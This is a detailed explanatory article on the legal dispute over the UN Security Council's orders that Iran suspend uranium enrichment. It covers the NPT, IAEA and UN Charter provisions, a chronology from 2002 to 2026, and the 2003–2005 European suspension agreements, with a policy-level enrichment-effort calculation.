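# The Security Council's demands that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and Iran's claim of a treaty right

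## What the dispute is about and the rules it turns on

The United Nations Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which Iran claims a treaty right to carry out. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium to a few per cent for reactor fuel or to about 90% for weapons. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. Their central demand was suspension, meaning a temporary, verified halt to enrichment-related activity. The Council acted under the UN Charter, in which member states agree to carry out its decisions. Iran refused to stop and cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, whose Article IV refers to an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Iran is a party to both the Charter and the NPT.

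The two positions have barely changed in twenty years. In June 2026 Iran still insisted that any agreement to end the war, which US and Israeli strikes had started on 28 February, include its right to enrich, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. In November Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, which relies on a single senior source for this claim.

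### Why one plant can serve a reactor or a bomb

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). To do its own enrichment, Iran built gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to partly separate the two isotopes. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many of them in a cascade, where each passes the richer gas to the next.

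Centrifuges do not limit enrichment to a fixed level, because an operator can feed the enriched uranium back into a cascade to enrich it further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, once found particles of up to 83.7% uranium-235 at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant, though it later treated its questions about them as resolved. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a long compliance history that the Congressional Research Service wrote for the US Congress, describes the episode.

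How close does reactor-grade uranium bring a state to a weapon? Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The unit expresses effort rather than energy, as SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* explains, and MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) adds that the energy and capital an ideal plant needs rise in proportion to it. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and waste, and let x be the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W and F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W). The separative work is then

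S = P·V(P) + W·V(W) − F·V(F), where V = (2x − 1)·ln[x / (1 − x)] for each stream.

Suppose a country makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% in two stages, the first ending at 3.67%, the limit Iran accepted in 2015. The waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 in the first stage and 0.711% in the second.

1. The values of V are 5.7713 at 0.3%, 4.8689 at 0.711%, 3.0277 at 3.67% and 1.7578 at 90%.
2. The second stage needs (0.90 − 0.00711) / (0.0367 − 0.00711) = 30.175 kg of 3.67% uranium as feed and leaves 29.175 kg of waste. Its work is 1.7578 + 29.175 × 4.8689 − 30.175 × 3.0277 = 52.4 SWU.
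3. In the first stage, each kilogram of 3.67% uranium takes (0.0367 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 8.1995 kg of natural uranium and leaves 7.1995 kg of waste. The work per kilogram is 3.0277 + 7.1995 × 5.7713 − 8.1995 × 4.8689 = 4.656 SWU, and for 30.175 kg it is 140.5 SWU.
4. The total is 192.9 SWU, of which the first stage accounts for 140.5, or 72.8%.

So about 73% of the enrichment effort is complete when the uranium is still fit only for a power reactor. Enrichment consists largely of removing uranium-238, and most of that removal happens in the first stage, which reduces about 247 kg of natural uranium to 30 kg. The second stage reduces those 30 kg to 1 kg.

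The figure depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. At 0.711% the second-stage waste has the composition of natural uranium, so the operator can use it as feed again, and the total of 192.9 SWU equals that of a single run from natural uranium to 90%. With waste at 0.3% in both stages, the total stays the same and the share of the work done by 3.67% falls to 64%, which is still more than half. On the original assumptions, about 98% of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 60%. Before the strikes of June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran held roughly 440 kg of uranium at that level, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

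Separative work measures only enrichment. A weapon also requires uranium metal and a working device, and a state may enrich for years without attempting to make either. The legal dispute arises because an inspector at a plant that enriches uranium to 3.67% U-235 cannot tell from the machines how the owner intends to use them.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids and protects

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party, including Iran, is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article II, these states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The article does not mention enrichment.

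Whether enrichment could still count as a step in "manufacture" depends on how much its purpose matters. William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in 1968 that facts showing a weapons purpose would tend to show a breach of Article II. His examples were building a prototype device and producing components useful only in such a device, and he thought a complete definition of "manufacture" impossible. The Congressional Research Service, which recounts his testimony, notes that not all experts accept apparent intention as a test. The NPT has no procedure for deciding that a party has broken it, and the Security Council has never declared Iran in violation.

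Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors verify that none goes to weapons. The safeguards must cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities anywhere under the state's control. Under the article's third paragraph, they must also comply with Article IV and avoid hampering a party's economic or technological development.

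Iran relies on the opening sentence of Article IV: "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of every party to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". (Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from handing over weapons or helping others to make them.) A second paragraph commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The opening sentence is in form a saving clause. It protects the right from the rest of the NPT, but its wording does not address limits from other sources, such as a Council decision.

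Lawyers read the clause in two ways. The legal scholar Dan Joyner, in Arms Control Law's *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right*, argues that it recognises a free-standing right that predates the NPT and covers the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. He relies on the Lotus principle, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, and accepts only two conditions: no manufacture of nuclear explosives, and a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The other reading, which Joyner attributes to some nuclear-weapon states, is that a party holds the right only while its programme is peaceful and conforms to Articles I and II. On this reading, a general right to nuclear energy need not include enrichment, since the text does not name it. Its supporters need a basis for excluding enrichment from the broad word "production". But the clause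 also requires "peaceful purposes", and Joyner leaves open who decides whether a state meets that condition. The Council did not deny the right. In Resolution 1803, for example, it acknowledged Iran's rights under Article IV while requiring the suspension to continue.

Article X also allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised the country's supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council.

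### What the IAEA can and cannot require

Iran's safeguards agreement, concluded in 1974, lets the IAEA demand a full declaration of certain nuclear materials and the facilities that hold them, and send inspectors to check it. In principle the agency may also verify that a state has no undeclared material, but it concedes that its tools for doing so are limited, because routine inspections go to places the state has declared.

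A further agreement, the additional protocol, gives inspectors wider access to sites and information, but it binds only states that accept it. Iran signed one in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in 2006. It applied the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021.

Without the protocol, the agency's strongest tool is the special inspection, which it can use when the information the state provides is not enough. The director general can call for one, and the Board of Governors, the body of member states that makes the agency's political decisions, may have to approve it. If the Board considers access essential and urgent, it can call on the state to grant it immediately, even during a formal dispute. If the state refuses, the matter can go to the Security Council.

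The IAEA has little authority to investigate weapons research that involves no nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, said in 2005 that the agency had no mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization, and that its task was to make sure states declare all their nuclear material.

The Board cannot order a state to stop enriching either. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, it can make a non-compliance finding, a decision that a state has breached its safeguards agreement. It then calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly, a step known as referral. Under Article III.B.4, the agency must also notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence. In September 2005 the Board went beyond asking Iran to remedy its breaches and urged it to suspend enrichment, ratify the additional protocol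 and reconsider a heavy-water reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service, Iran had no international legal obligation to comply with those requests. Making them binding required action by the Security Council.

### What the Charter lets the Council do

The Security Council draws its powers from the UN Charter. In Article 24, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The article also requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles. In Article 25, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". The word "decisions" matters when drafting Council texts because not all of them are binding. The statement on Iran that the Council's president issued in March 2006 was not legally binding, but the resolution that followed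 was.

Chapter VII gives the Council its stronger powers. Under Article 39 the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and then recommends or decides what to do. Before that, Article 40 allows the Council a milder step, which is to call on the parties to comply with provisional measures that keep the situation from getting worse. Such measures are "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned", and the Council must take account of a failure to comply. The Council first made Iran's suspension mandatory under Article 40, and a provisional halt of that kind can bind a state without settling the argument about its rights.

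The Council imposed its sanctions on Iran under Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, including the complete or partial interruption of economic relations. Article 42 covers the use of force, and the Council did not invoke it in the Iran resolutions. Either kind of measure needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) can veto it.

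Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether this defeats Iran's case, because Article IV of the NPT refers to a right rather than an obligation.

### The course of the dispute, 2002 to 2026

Sources disagree on the date of the Board's latest non-compliance finding. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) places it in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service, which quotes the resolution, gives 12 June 2025 and adds that the Board's June 2026 resolution contained no new finding. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* also gives 12 June 2025, which is the better supported date. The diplomacy of 2026 is harder to establish because the terms reached the public partly through officials.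 The terms of the June memorandum come from a draft that US officials read aloud to journalists, as reported in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service supplies the dates below, except where a row names another source.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian exile group reveals nuclear facilities that Iran had not disclosed to the IAEA |
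| October 2003 | Iran agrees with France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) to suspend enrichment voluntarily |
| November 2004 | Iran and the E3 conclude a more detailed suspension agreement |
| August 2005 | Iran resumes uranium conversion, the step that produces the gas for centrifuges |
| 24 September 2005 | The IAEA Board finds Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement |
| 4 February 2006 | The Board refers Iran to the Security Council |
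| 2006 | Resolution 1696 makes suspension mandatory |
| 2006 | Resolution 1737 imposes the first sanctions |
| 2007 | Resolution 1747 imposes further restrictions |
| 2008 | Resolution 1803 imposes further restrictions; Resolution 1835 reaffirms the earlier demands |
| 2010 | Resolution 1929 imposes the last round of restrictions |
| 24 November 2013 | Iran and six powers agree the Joint Plan of Action (JPOA), an interim deal |
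| July 2015 | They conclude the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA); the Council adopts Resolution 2231 on 20 July |
| 16 January 2016 | The requirements of the earlier resolutions end |
| 8 May 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave the JCPOA |
| July 2019 | The IAEA begins to verify Iranian activity above the JCPOA limits |
| 20 August 2020 | The United States tries to trigger snapback, the procedure for restoring the old resolutions; the Council's president denies its standing to do so |
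| 12 June 2025 | The Board makes a second non-compliance finding |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran; the United States joins on 21 June |
| 28 August 2025 | The E3 invoke snapback |
| 27 September 2025 | The earlier resolutions return, over the objections of China, Iran and Russia |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran; the IAEA stops almost all inspections |
| April 2026 | A ceasefire takes effect, according to AFP |
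| June 2026 | A US–Iranian memorandum calls for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP; fighting resumes 15 days after the June ceasefire agreement, by the Iranian foreign minister's account in Hindustan Times |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board refers Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions; Russia and China vote against, according to Arms Control Association |
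| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA reports that it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News |

These dates follow a sequence that anyone drafting or judging a similar demand would have to work through: asking for a voluntary halt, establishing grounds for compulsion, ordering the halt, defending the order against the claimed right, enforcing it, settling, and restoring the order if the settlement fails. Most of these steps have a date, but defending the order has none and has gone on longer than the others. On 7 June 2026, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had no obligations under the earlier resolutions because Resolution 2231 had terminated them.

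## Asking for a voluntary suspension: the 2003 and 2004 agreements

France, Germany and the United Kingdom twice asked Iran to halt enrichment temporarily, in Tehran in October 2003 and in Paris in November 2004, without asking it to concede that it had no right to enrich. Requests from the IAEA Board had already failed. In June 2003 the Board encouraged Iran not to feed uranium into the centrifuges at Natanz, its new enrichment site. Iran began testing the centrifuges with uranium that month and accelerated the tests in August, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Deadline Looming, European Foreign Ministers Strike Deal*.

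Unlike the Board, the E3 could offer Iran help in avoiding a report to the Security Council. According to *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* (Ford 2012), American diplomats wanted the Board to make such a report, and the E3 would act to block it if Iran suspended enrichment. Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, is a severe critic of Iran, but his description is consistent with the Tehran text, in which the European ministers said that full implementation should allow the Board to resolve "the immediate situation".

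### The Tehran statement and its missing definition

The *Tehran Declaration* (2003), reproduced by the British Parliament's Select Committee on Foreign Affairs, contains the joint statement of 21 October 2003 by Iran and the British, French and German foreign ministers. Iran promised to cooperate fully with the IAEA, sign the additional protocol and follow it before ratification. It said it had a right to develop peaceful nuclear energy but had "decided voluntarily" to suspend all uranium enrichment and reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) "as defined by the IAEA". The ministers recognised Iran's right to peaceful use "in accordance with the NPT" and said Iran could expect easier access to modern technology once their concerns were resolved.

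The statement gave no starting date. On 26 October a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry said the suspension had been in force since the agreement and Iran would end it "any time we feel it is necessary", according to Dawn's *Iran suspends enrichment* (2003). A day later a government spokesman said Iran had not yet set a date. The IAEA director general's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) records that Iran shut down its 164-centrifuge cascade at Natanz in November 2003.

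The definition of enrichment caused more trouble than the date. Andreas Persbo, a researcher at VERTIC, a London institute that studies treaty verification, explains in *Raising the stakes* (2005) that "as defined by the IAEA" could have two meanings. It could refer to the agency's definition before the statement, in which case Iran knew what it had promised. Or it could leave the agency free to redefine enrichment as it wished, and so to enlarge the promise later.

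Two activities fell into this gap. Manufacturing centrifuge components adds to a state's future capacity without enriching anything. Uranium conversion turns ore concentrate (yellowcake) into uranium hexafluoride for the centrifuges. Iran maintained that the IAEA secretariat had originally placed the conversion plant at Esfahan outside any definition of "enrichment-related activities".

In February 2004, after talks with the E3 in Brussels, Iran agreed to extend the suspension to assembling centrifuges and manufacturing components. The IAEA (2004) reported that June that Iran had told it verification could begin on 10 April. Iran says the E3 promised in return to seek recognition of Iran's efforts at the Board's June meeting, and that they did not keep this promise until November.

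According to Ford, inspectors found that component production had not stopped everywhere. Iran and the agency also argued over whether the promise covered producing uranium hexafluoride at Esfahan. In June 2004 Iran announced that it would resume making and testing centrifuge components and run tests with uranium at the conversion plant. In September the Board "deeply regretted" that Iran had fallen well short of its commitments as the agency understood them, and that it had since reversed some of them.

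The most important part of the suspension survived past June, so Ford overstates the case in writing that it "dissolved entirely" that month. When inspectors visited Natanz on 11 October 2004, the cascade had not run since the shutdown and no more gas had entered the centrifuges there. Iran had resumed making centrifuges and the gas to feed them.

That distinction mattered a great deal at Esfahan. Between March and June 2004, Iran produced 40 to 45 kg of uranium hexafluoride in tests there. In August it began a larger test with 37 tonnes of yellowcake. By mid-October this had yielded about 2 tonnes of uranium tetrafluoride, which is converted to hexafluoride in the next step, but there was no sign of hexafluoride itself. On 25 November, ElBaradei (2004) reported in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* that Iran had made 3.5 tonnes of uranium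 hexafluoride between the Board's September meeting and the start of the new, full suspension. Iran must therefore have made most of it in the last weeks before the halt.

Uranium makes up about 68% of the gas by weight, so 3.5 tonnes contains roughly 2.4 tonnes of uranium. The earlier calculation used 247 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram enriched to 90%, so this is enough feed for a little under 10 kg. The stock was small, and the IAEA put it under surveillance. But Iran had gained experience running the plant while the two sides disputed whether it was allowed to.

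### The Paris Agreement

The E3 and Iran addressed the problem of definition in the agreement they signed on 15 November 2004, with the support of the European Union's foreign policy chief. Its text appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives of France* (2004). Instead of referring to an IAEA definition, the parties listed what Iran would suspend:

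- any production or import of centrifuges and centrifuge parts
- any work to assemble, install, test or run centrifuges
- any work to separate plutonium, or to build or run a plant for that purpose
- all tests or production at any uranium conversion installation

The last item extended the suspension to Esfahan, so neither side could later claim the text was unclear about it. Iran also agreed that the IAEA would verify the suspension before the Board met later that month.

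The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program* notes that Iran had long demanded a political settlement that preserved its claimed right to produce nuclear fuel, and that the agreement's wording met this demand. The E3 recognised Iran's rights under the NPT, "exercised in conformity with its obligations", and accepted that the suspension was "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". But the parties also agreed that sustaining the suspension would be "essential for the continuation of the overall process". Iran could therefore resume enrichment without breaking a legal duty, but doing so would end the talks and forfeit whatever it hoped to gain from them.

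Iran hoped to gain economic and security benefits from the suspension. The European Union would resume negotiations on a trade agreement once the IAEA had verified the halt, and the E3 would support opening talks on Iran's accession to the World Trade Organization. The long-term agreement was to include "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, in exchange for firm guarantees on nuclear, technological and economic cooperation and firm commitments on security.

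The parties signed a text that never defined "objective guarantees", which left each side's preferred outcome possible. Iran took the phrase to mean inspections and technical limits on an enrichment programme that would go ahead. The E3 wanted no enrichment programme, and had made this known before the Paris agreement. A press report from November 2004, reposted by Global Policy Forum, quotes a three-page European proposal that Iran should "cease to develop or operate" facilities capable of producing fissile material, including any for enrichment.

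Verification went well at first. ElBaradei told the Board on 25 November that the agency had confirmed the suspension, except that Iran wanted to use up to 20 sets of centrifuge components for research, without nuclear material. Three days later Iran agreed to let the agency place the components under surveillance (ElBaradei, *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, 2004). On 29 November the Board welcomed the suspension in a resolution adopted without a vote (Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado, *IAEA Board Welcomes EU-Iran Agreement*). The Board repeated that the measure was voluntary and not legally binding, but also called it essential to addressing the outstanding issues. Hossein Mousavian, an Iranian negotiator, told the state news agency IRNA (2004) that the voluntary wording and the absence of a legal obligation were key points for Iran.

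### The offer of August 2005 and the restart at Esfahan

The negotiations began in December 2004 and soon reached the question that the Paris agreement had left open. On 23 March 2005 Iran proposed to enrich uranium only to low levels, to limit output to the contingency needs of its power reactors and to convert all the product into fuel rods immediately, which would make further enrichment harder. It would start enrichment in stages and accept a permanent presence of IAEA inspectors at its conversion and enrichment plants. Iran says that it also suggested that the IAEA design the guarantees, and that one of the three European governments agreed but the other two did not.

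In a memorandum that the IAEA (2005) circulated to its Board, the E3 objected that Iran's proposals depended on an early return to making fissile material "without a comprehensible explanation of the civilian use". Persbo's figures support their doubt. The Esfahan plant could produce about 200 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride a year, but the reactors Iran planned would need about 1,800. He concluded that the early stages of Iran's fuel cycle were too small for its power programme but well suited to a weapons programme. Iran could answer that a plant meant only for contingency fuel would not need to supply every reactor.

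In Geneva on 25 May, the E3 promised comprehensive proposals by the end of July or early August, and Iran agreed to extend the suspension for two more months. On 1 August, before the proposals arrived, Iran notified the IAEA that it would restart conversion at Esfahan. The E3 warned the next day that doing so would end the talks, according to *Iran Pushes Back Nuclear Deadline* (2005), a news report.

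Their offer reached Tehran on 5 August. The full text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 8 August 2005 received from the Resident Representatives of France* (2005), recognises Iran's rights under Article IV of the NPT. It also asks Iran for "a binding commitment not to pursue fuel cycle activities" other than building and running light-water power and research reactors. Ministers would review the agreement every ten years, but any change would need the explicit consent of both sides, so Iran could not have resumed enrichment under the agreement without European consent, however long it had complied. The E3 also proposed a joint group to find other uses for the idle equipment and other work for the staff, which is hard to reconcile with a temporary halt.

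The E3 also asked Iran to ratify the additional protocol by the end of 2005, promise never to leave the NPT, stop building its heavy-water reactor at Arak and send used fuel back to its suppliers. In return, they offered to help set up a five-year reserve of reactor fuel in a third country and a procedure for finding another supplier if one failed to deliver for reasons unrelated to proliferation. France and the United Kingdom would reaffirm an existing pledge, subject to exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against states like Iran. The economic offers included support for trade talks, sales of aircraft parts and a declaration that Europe regarded Iran as a long-term source of oil and gas.

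Iran rejected the offer. It had already warned in Geneva that it would not accept an attempt to turn objective guarantees into cessation or a long-term suspension. On 8 August it began feeding yellowcake into the first part of the process at Esfahan, and on 10 August it removed the IAEA's seals from the remaining process lines. It had notified the agency in advance, and the agency had installed cameras. With the cameras in place, the restart did not breach the NPT, according to a news story on Scoop. Iran kept enrichment itself suspended for the time being.

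### Two accounts of the failure

Iran set out its case in the note of 1 August, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005). It accused the E3 of prolonging the talks so that the suspension would last until a permanent halt had become "a fait accompli". It argued that each concession had led to a wider demand, first to suspend enrichment, then work on components, then conversion. The offer the E3 made four days later supports much of this complaint, since they wanted a permanent halt.

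But the Paris text called only for a "mutually acceptable" agreement. It did not promise Iran that enrichment would resume, and the E3 were free to argue that it should end permanently. Iran also argued that the agency had not originally counted conversion as enrichment-related. That defence was weak by August 2005, because nine months earlier Iran had accepted a suspension that explicitly included conversion.

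The E3 based their complaint on that acceptance. In their memorandum, they described the restart as inconsistent with the suspension the Board had requested. They had also told Iran, in the letter accompanying the offer, that they remained open to other proposals. Iran had agreed to sustain the suspension while negotiations proceeded, so restarting a listed activity while declaring itself ready to keep negotiating departed from the terms, even if it broke no law.

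A harsher charge is that Iran used the talks to buy time. The E3 did not make this charge in the memorandum, but some evidence suggests it. Iran avoided a referral throughout the negotiations, and it kept developing its conversion plant in 2004. The Europeans also gained time. According to Ford's chronology, Iran did not feed gas into the Natanz cascades again until February 2006, more than two years after the shutdown.

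Persbo blamed both sides for entering the talks with "conflicting and inflexible preconditions". He pointed out that the legal duty to negotiate in good faith governs how parties behave but does not guarantee a result. His view that both sides were at fault fits the documents better than either side's official account. Iran would not give up enrichment and the E3 would accept no other guarantee, so the longer the talks ran, the more each side could suspect the other of stalling.

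### What voluntary wording gave and cost

The word "voluntary" made the two agreements possible. Iran insisted that nobody could oblige it to suspend a right it called inalienable, and it probably would not have signed a text that required it to do so. The E3 obtained an inspected halt without first having to get Iran to accept their reading of Article IV.

The weakness of a voluntary suspension became clear after the restart. In its resolution of 11 August, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the IAEA Board expressed "serious concern" and urged Iran to restore the full suspension, but on "the same voluntary, non-legally binding basis" as before. Iran had already argued in its note that no wording by the Board could turn a voluntary measure into "an essential element for anything". In *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, an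 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Reed (2006) argued that the Security Council's later order overrode Iran's claims, but conceded that the IAEA could not require the suspension.

If the promise had been binding, the E3 could have complained of a breach, but the Board would not have gained any power that its Statute lacks. Even without a binding promise, more precise terms might have helped. The parties at Paris learned from the Tehran statement and listed the suspended activities one by one. They did not set a notice period for resuming, a date for settling the meaning of "objective guarantees" or a procedure for disputes. Iran might have accepted such terms without conceding anything about its right, and the E3 could have invoked them in August 2005, when they could only express disappointment.

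Iran had breached its binding safeguards agreement by failing to declare nuclear material and facilities. The Board could still act on those breaches, because the voluntary wording of the suspension agreements did not excuse them, and it based its September 2005 non-compliance finding on them.

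## Establishing grounds for Council action: safeguards breaches, lost confidence and a threat to the peace

On 24 September 2005, six weeks after asking Iran in vain to restore its voluntary suspension, the IAEA Board adopted a resolution with two findings. The first was that Iran's "many failures and breaches" of its safeguards agreement, which, unlike the suspension, was binding, constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute. The second was that Iran's concealment, the nature of its activities and "the resulting absence of confidence" in a purely peaceful programme had raised questions within the Security Council's competence, the wording used in Article III.B.4.

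The breach finding rested on conduct that inspectors had documented, while the confidence finding concerned what other states could believe about Iran's purposes. When the Council ordered the suspension ten months later, it relied mainly on doubt. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006) summarizes the Council's concern that, after more than three years, the IAEA still could not provide assurances about undeclared material and activities.

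### What Iran had failed to declare

Most of the breaches were failures to report. Iran imported uranium hexafluoride and other uranium compounds in 1991 but did not tell the agency until February 2003. According to Ford, Iran argued that the shipment was too small to report because it fell below one "effective kilogram", a safeguards unit that weights uranium by its enrichment. The agency replied that Iran had to report all such imports, and that the threshold determined only whether it also had to give advance notice.

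Iran used some of that gas to test centrifuges at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company. It first told the agency that inspectors had no authority to visit, saying it held no undeclared nuclear material. It then renovated the site before letting them in, but their samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Iran had earlier blamed the missing gas on leaking valves, but now admitted the tests. It also admitted to enriching uranium with lasers and to separating plutonium in secret experiments.

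These were serious breaches, but none of them amounted to making a weapon. The Board based its breach finding on the director general's November 2003 report, in which the agency also said it had no evidence to date linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. Iran's UN ambassador, Javad Zarif, later reminded the Security Council of that statement.

The timing is open to criticism too. Nearly two years passed between that report and the finding, and the Board acknowledged in its resolution that Iran had made good progress in correcting the breaches. In the meantime, Iran had restarted conversion at Esfahan, which broke no treaty. Zarif argued that the restart was the only reason for involving the Council. He was probably right about the motive, but the Board's delay did not cancel the breaches.

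Ford criticises the delay from the opposite side. He argues that the agency violated its own Statute for about two years to protect Iran, because under Article XII.C the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council. He counts from when the agency's staff had documented the breaches. If the duty arises only once the Board has made a finding, the delay was a little over four months. Even so, the Board's position was weak, because it had made the finding and expressly put off the report.

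### The votes in Vienna

The resolution of September 2005 passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. According to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005), Venezuela voted against, and Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa were among those abstaining. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) took the split as evidence that there was no international consensus. The Board also left the timing and content of the Article XII.C report and the Article III.B.4 notification to be decided later. The United States said afterwards that it had accepted this delay, and another in November, to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy.

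Iran then announced that it would resume centrifuge research on 9 January 2006, and it removed the agency's seals at Natanz and two other sites over the next two days. The Board met in special session and on 4 February voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006) records that Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. There were five more votes in favour than in September, because Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen had abstained then and now voted yes. Ten of the 35 seats had changed hands in between, but this did not affect the total in favour, since five supporters had left and five new members voted yes. The Russian and Chinese votes mattered most, since either country could have vetoed any further action by the Council.

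Ford treats the Board's referral as the overdue report under Article XII.C of the Statute. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006), made on the day of the vote, cited both that article and Article III.B.4. The Board's instruction to the director general was broader than either article. He was to tell the Council which steps the Board required of Iran, and to send it every IAEA report and resolution on the matter.

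The language about suspending enrichment grew stronger over ten months, although the Board acquired no new power in that time. In September 2005 the Board urged Iran to suspend enrichment. In February 2006 it "deemed it necessary" for Iran to do so, and the director general told the Council that the step was "required of Iran by the Board". By July the British ambassador was speaking of making "the IAEA-required suspension mandatory". Judging such an order therefore involves tracing the "requirement" to the body that first made it and checking whether that body had the power to require anything.

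According to DW, Iran's chief delegate in Vienna, Javad Vaidi, told reporters that the resolution had no legal or technical grounds. That claim goes too far, because the September finding rested on documented breaches that Iran had largely admitted. Vaidi also said that a new Iranian law obliged the government to begin full-scale enrichment if the Board made a referral. Two days after the vote, Iran stopped applying the additional protocol. As a result of the referral, the agency therefore lost some of the access it needed to answer the questions it had just sent to the Security Council.

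### What the Council had before it

The Council received two reports by ElBaradei, dated 27 February and 28 April 2006. In the February report, the IAEA said it had accounted for all the nuclear material Iran had declared and had seen no diversion to weapons, but could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared material or activities.

Some of the evidence favoured Iran. Analysis of a centrifuge from the same supply network tended to support its claim that most of the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported equipment. Inspectors who visited buildings at Parchin, a military site, noticed nothing unusual, and their samples contained no sign of nuclear material.

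Other evidence pointed towards weapons without proving that Iran was building one:

- Iran held a 15-page document on turning uranium hexafluoride into metal and casting the metal into hemispheres, a shape used in weapon components. Iran said that the smuggling network had supplied it unasked. The document lacked dimensions, and the agency had no indication that anyone had used it, but Iran refused to hand over a copy.
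- The agency had information about alleged studies, known as the Green Salt Project, on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile re-entry vehicle. Iran called the documents fabricated and would discuss only the conversion work.
- A physics centre set up to advise the defence ministry had tried to buy equipment that could be useful for enrichment. Its former head told inspectors in February that the equipment was for a university.

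ElBaradei also reported that the agency could not resolve these matters with its ordinary legal powers. It needed "full transparency" that went beyond the safeguards agreement and the additional protocol, including interviews, purchasing records and visits to military workshops. So Iran could have met every legal duty it then had and still failed to gain the Board's confidence.

In the Council debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *5500th meeting* (2006), Zarif also objected that the agency had not ruled out undeclared activity in 45 other countries, including 14 in Europe and several members of the Council. He said that one of the resolution's three sponsors was among them, meaning Germany, since the other two, Britain and France, are nuclear-weapon states. Zarif was right that the missing assurance did not by itself distinguish Iran from those countries, but ElBaradei's reasons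 for expecting the process to take longer in Iran did: the years of undeclared work, the document on uranium metal and the unexplained role of the military.

### Did the Council find a threat to the peace?

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace before it orders measures. It adopted Resolution 1696 on 31 July 2006 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. In the preamble it expressed concern at the "proliferation risks" of Iran's programme. It acted under Article 40 but did not state anywhere in the resolution that the programme was a threat to the peace.

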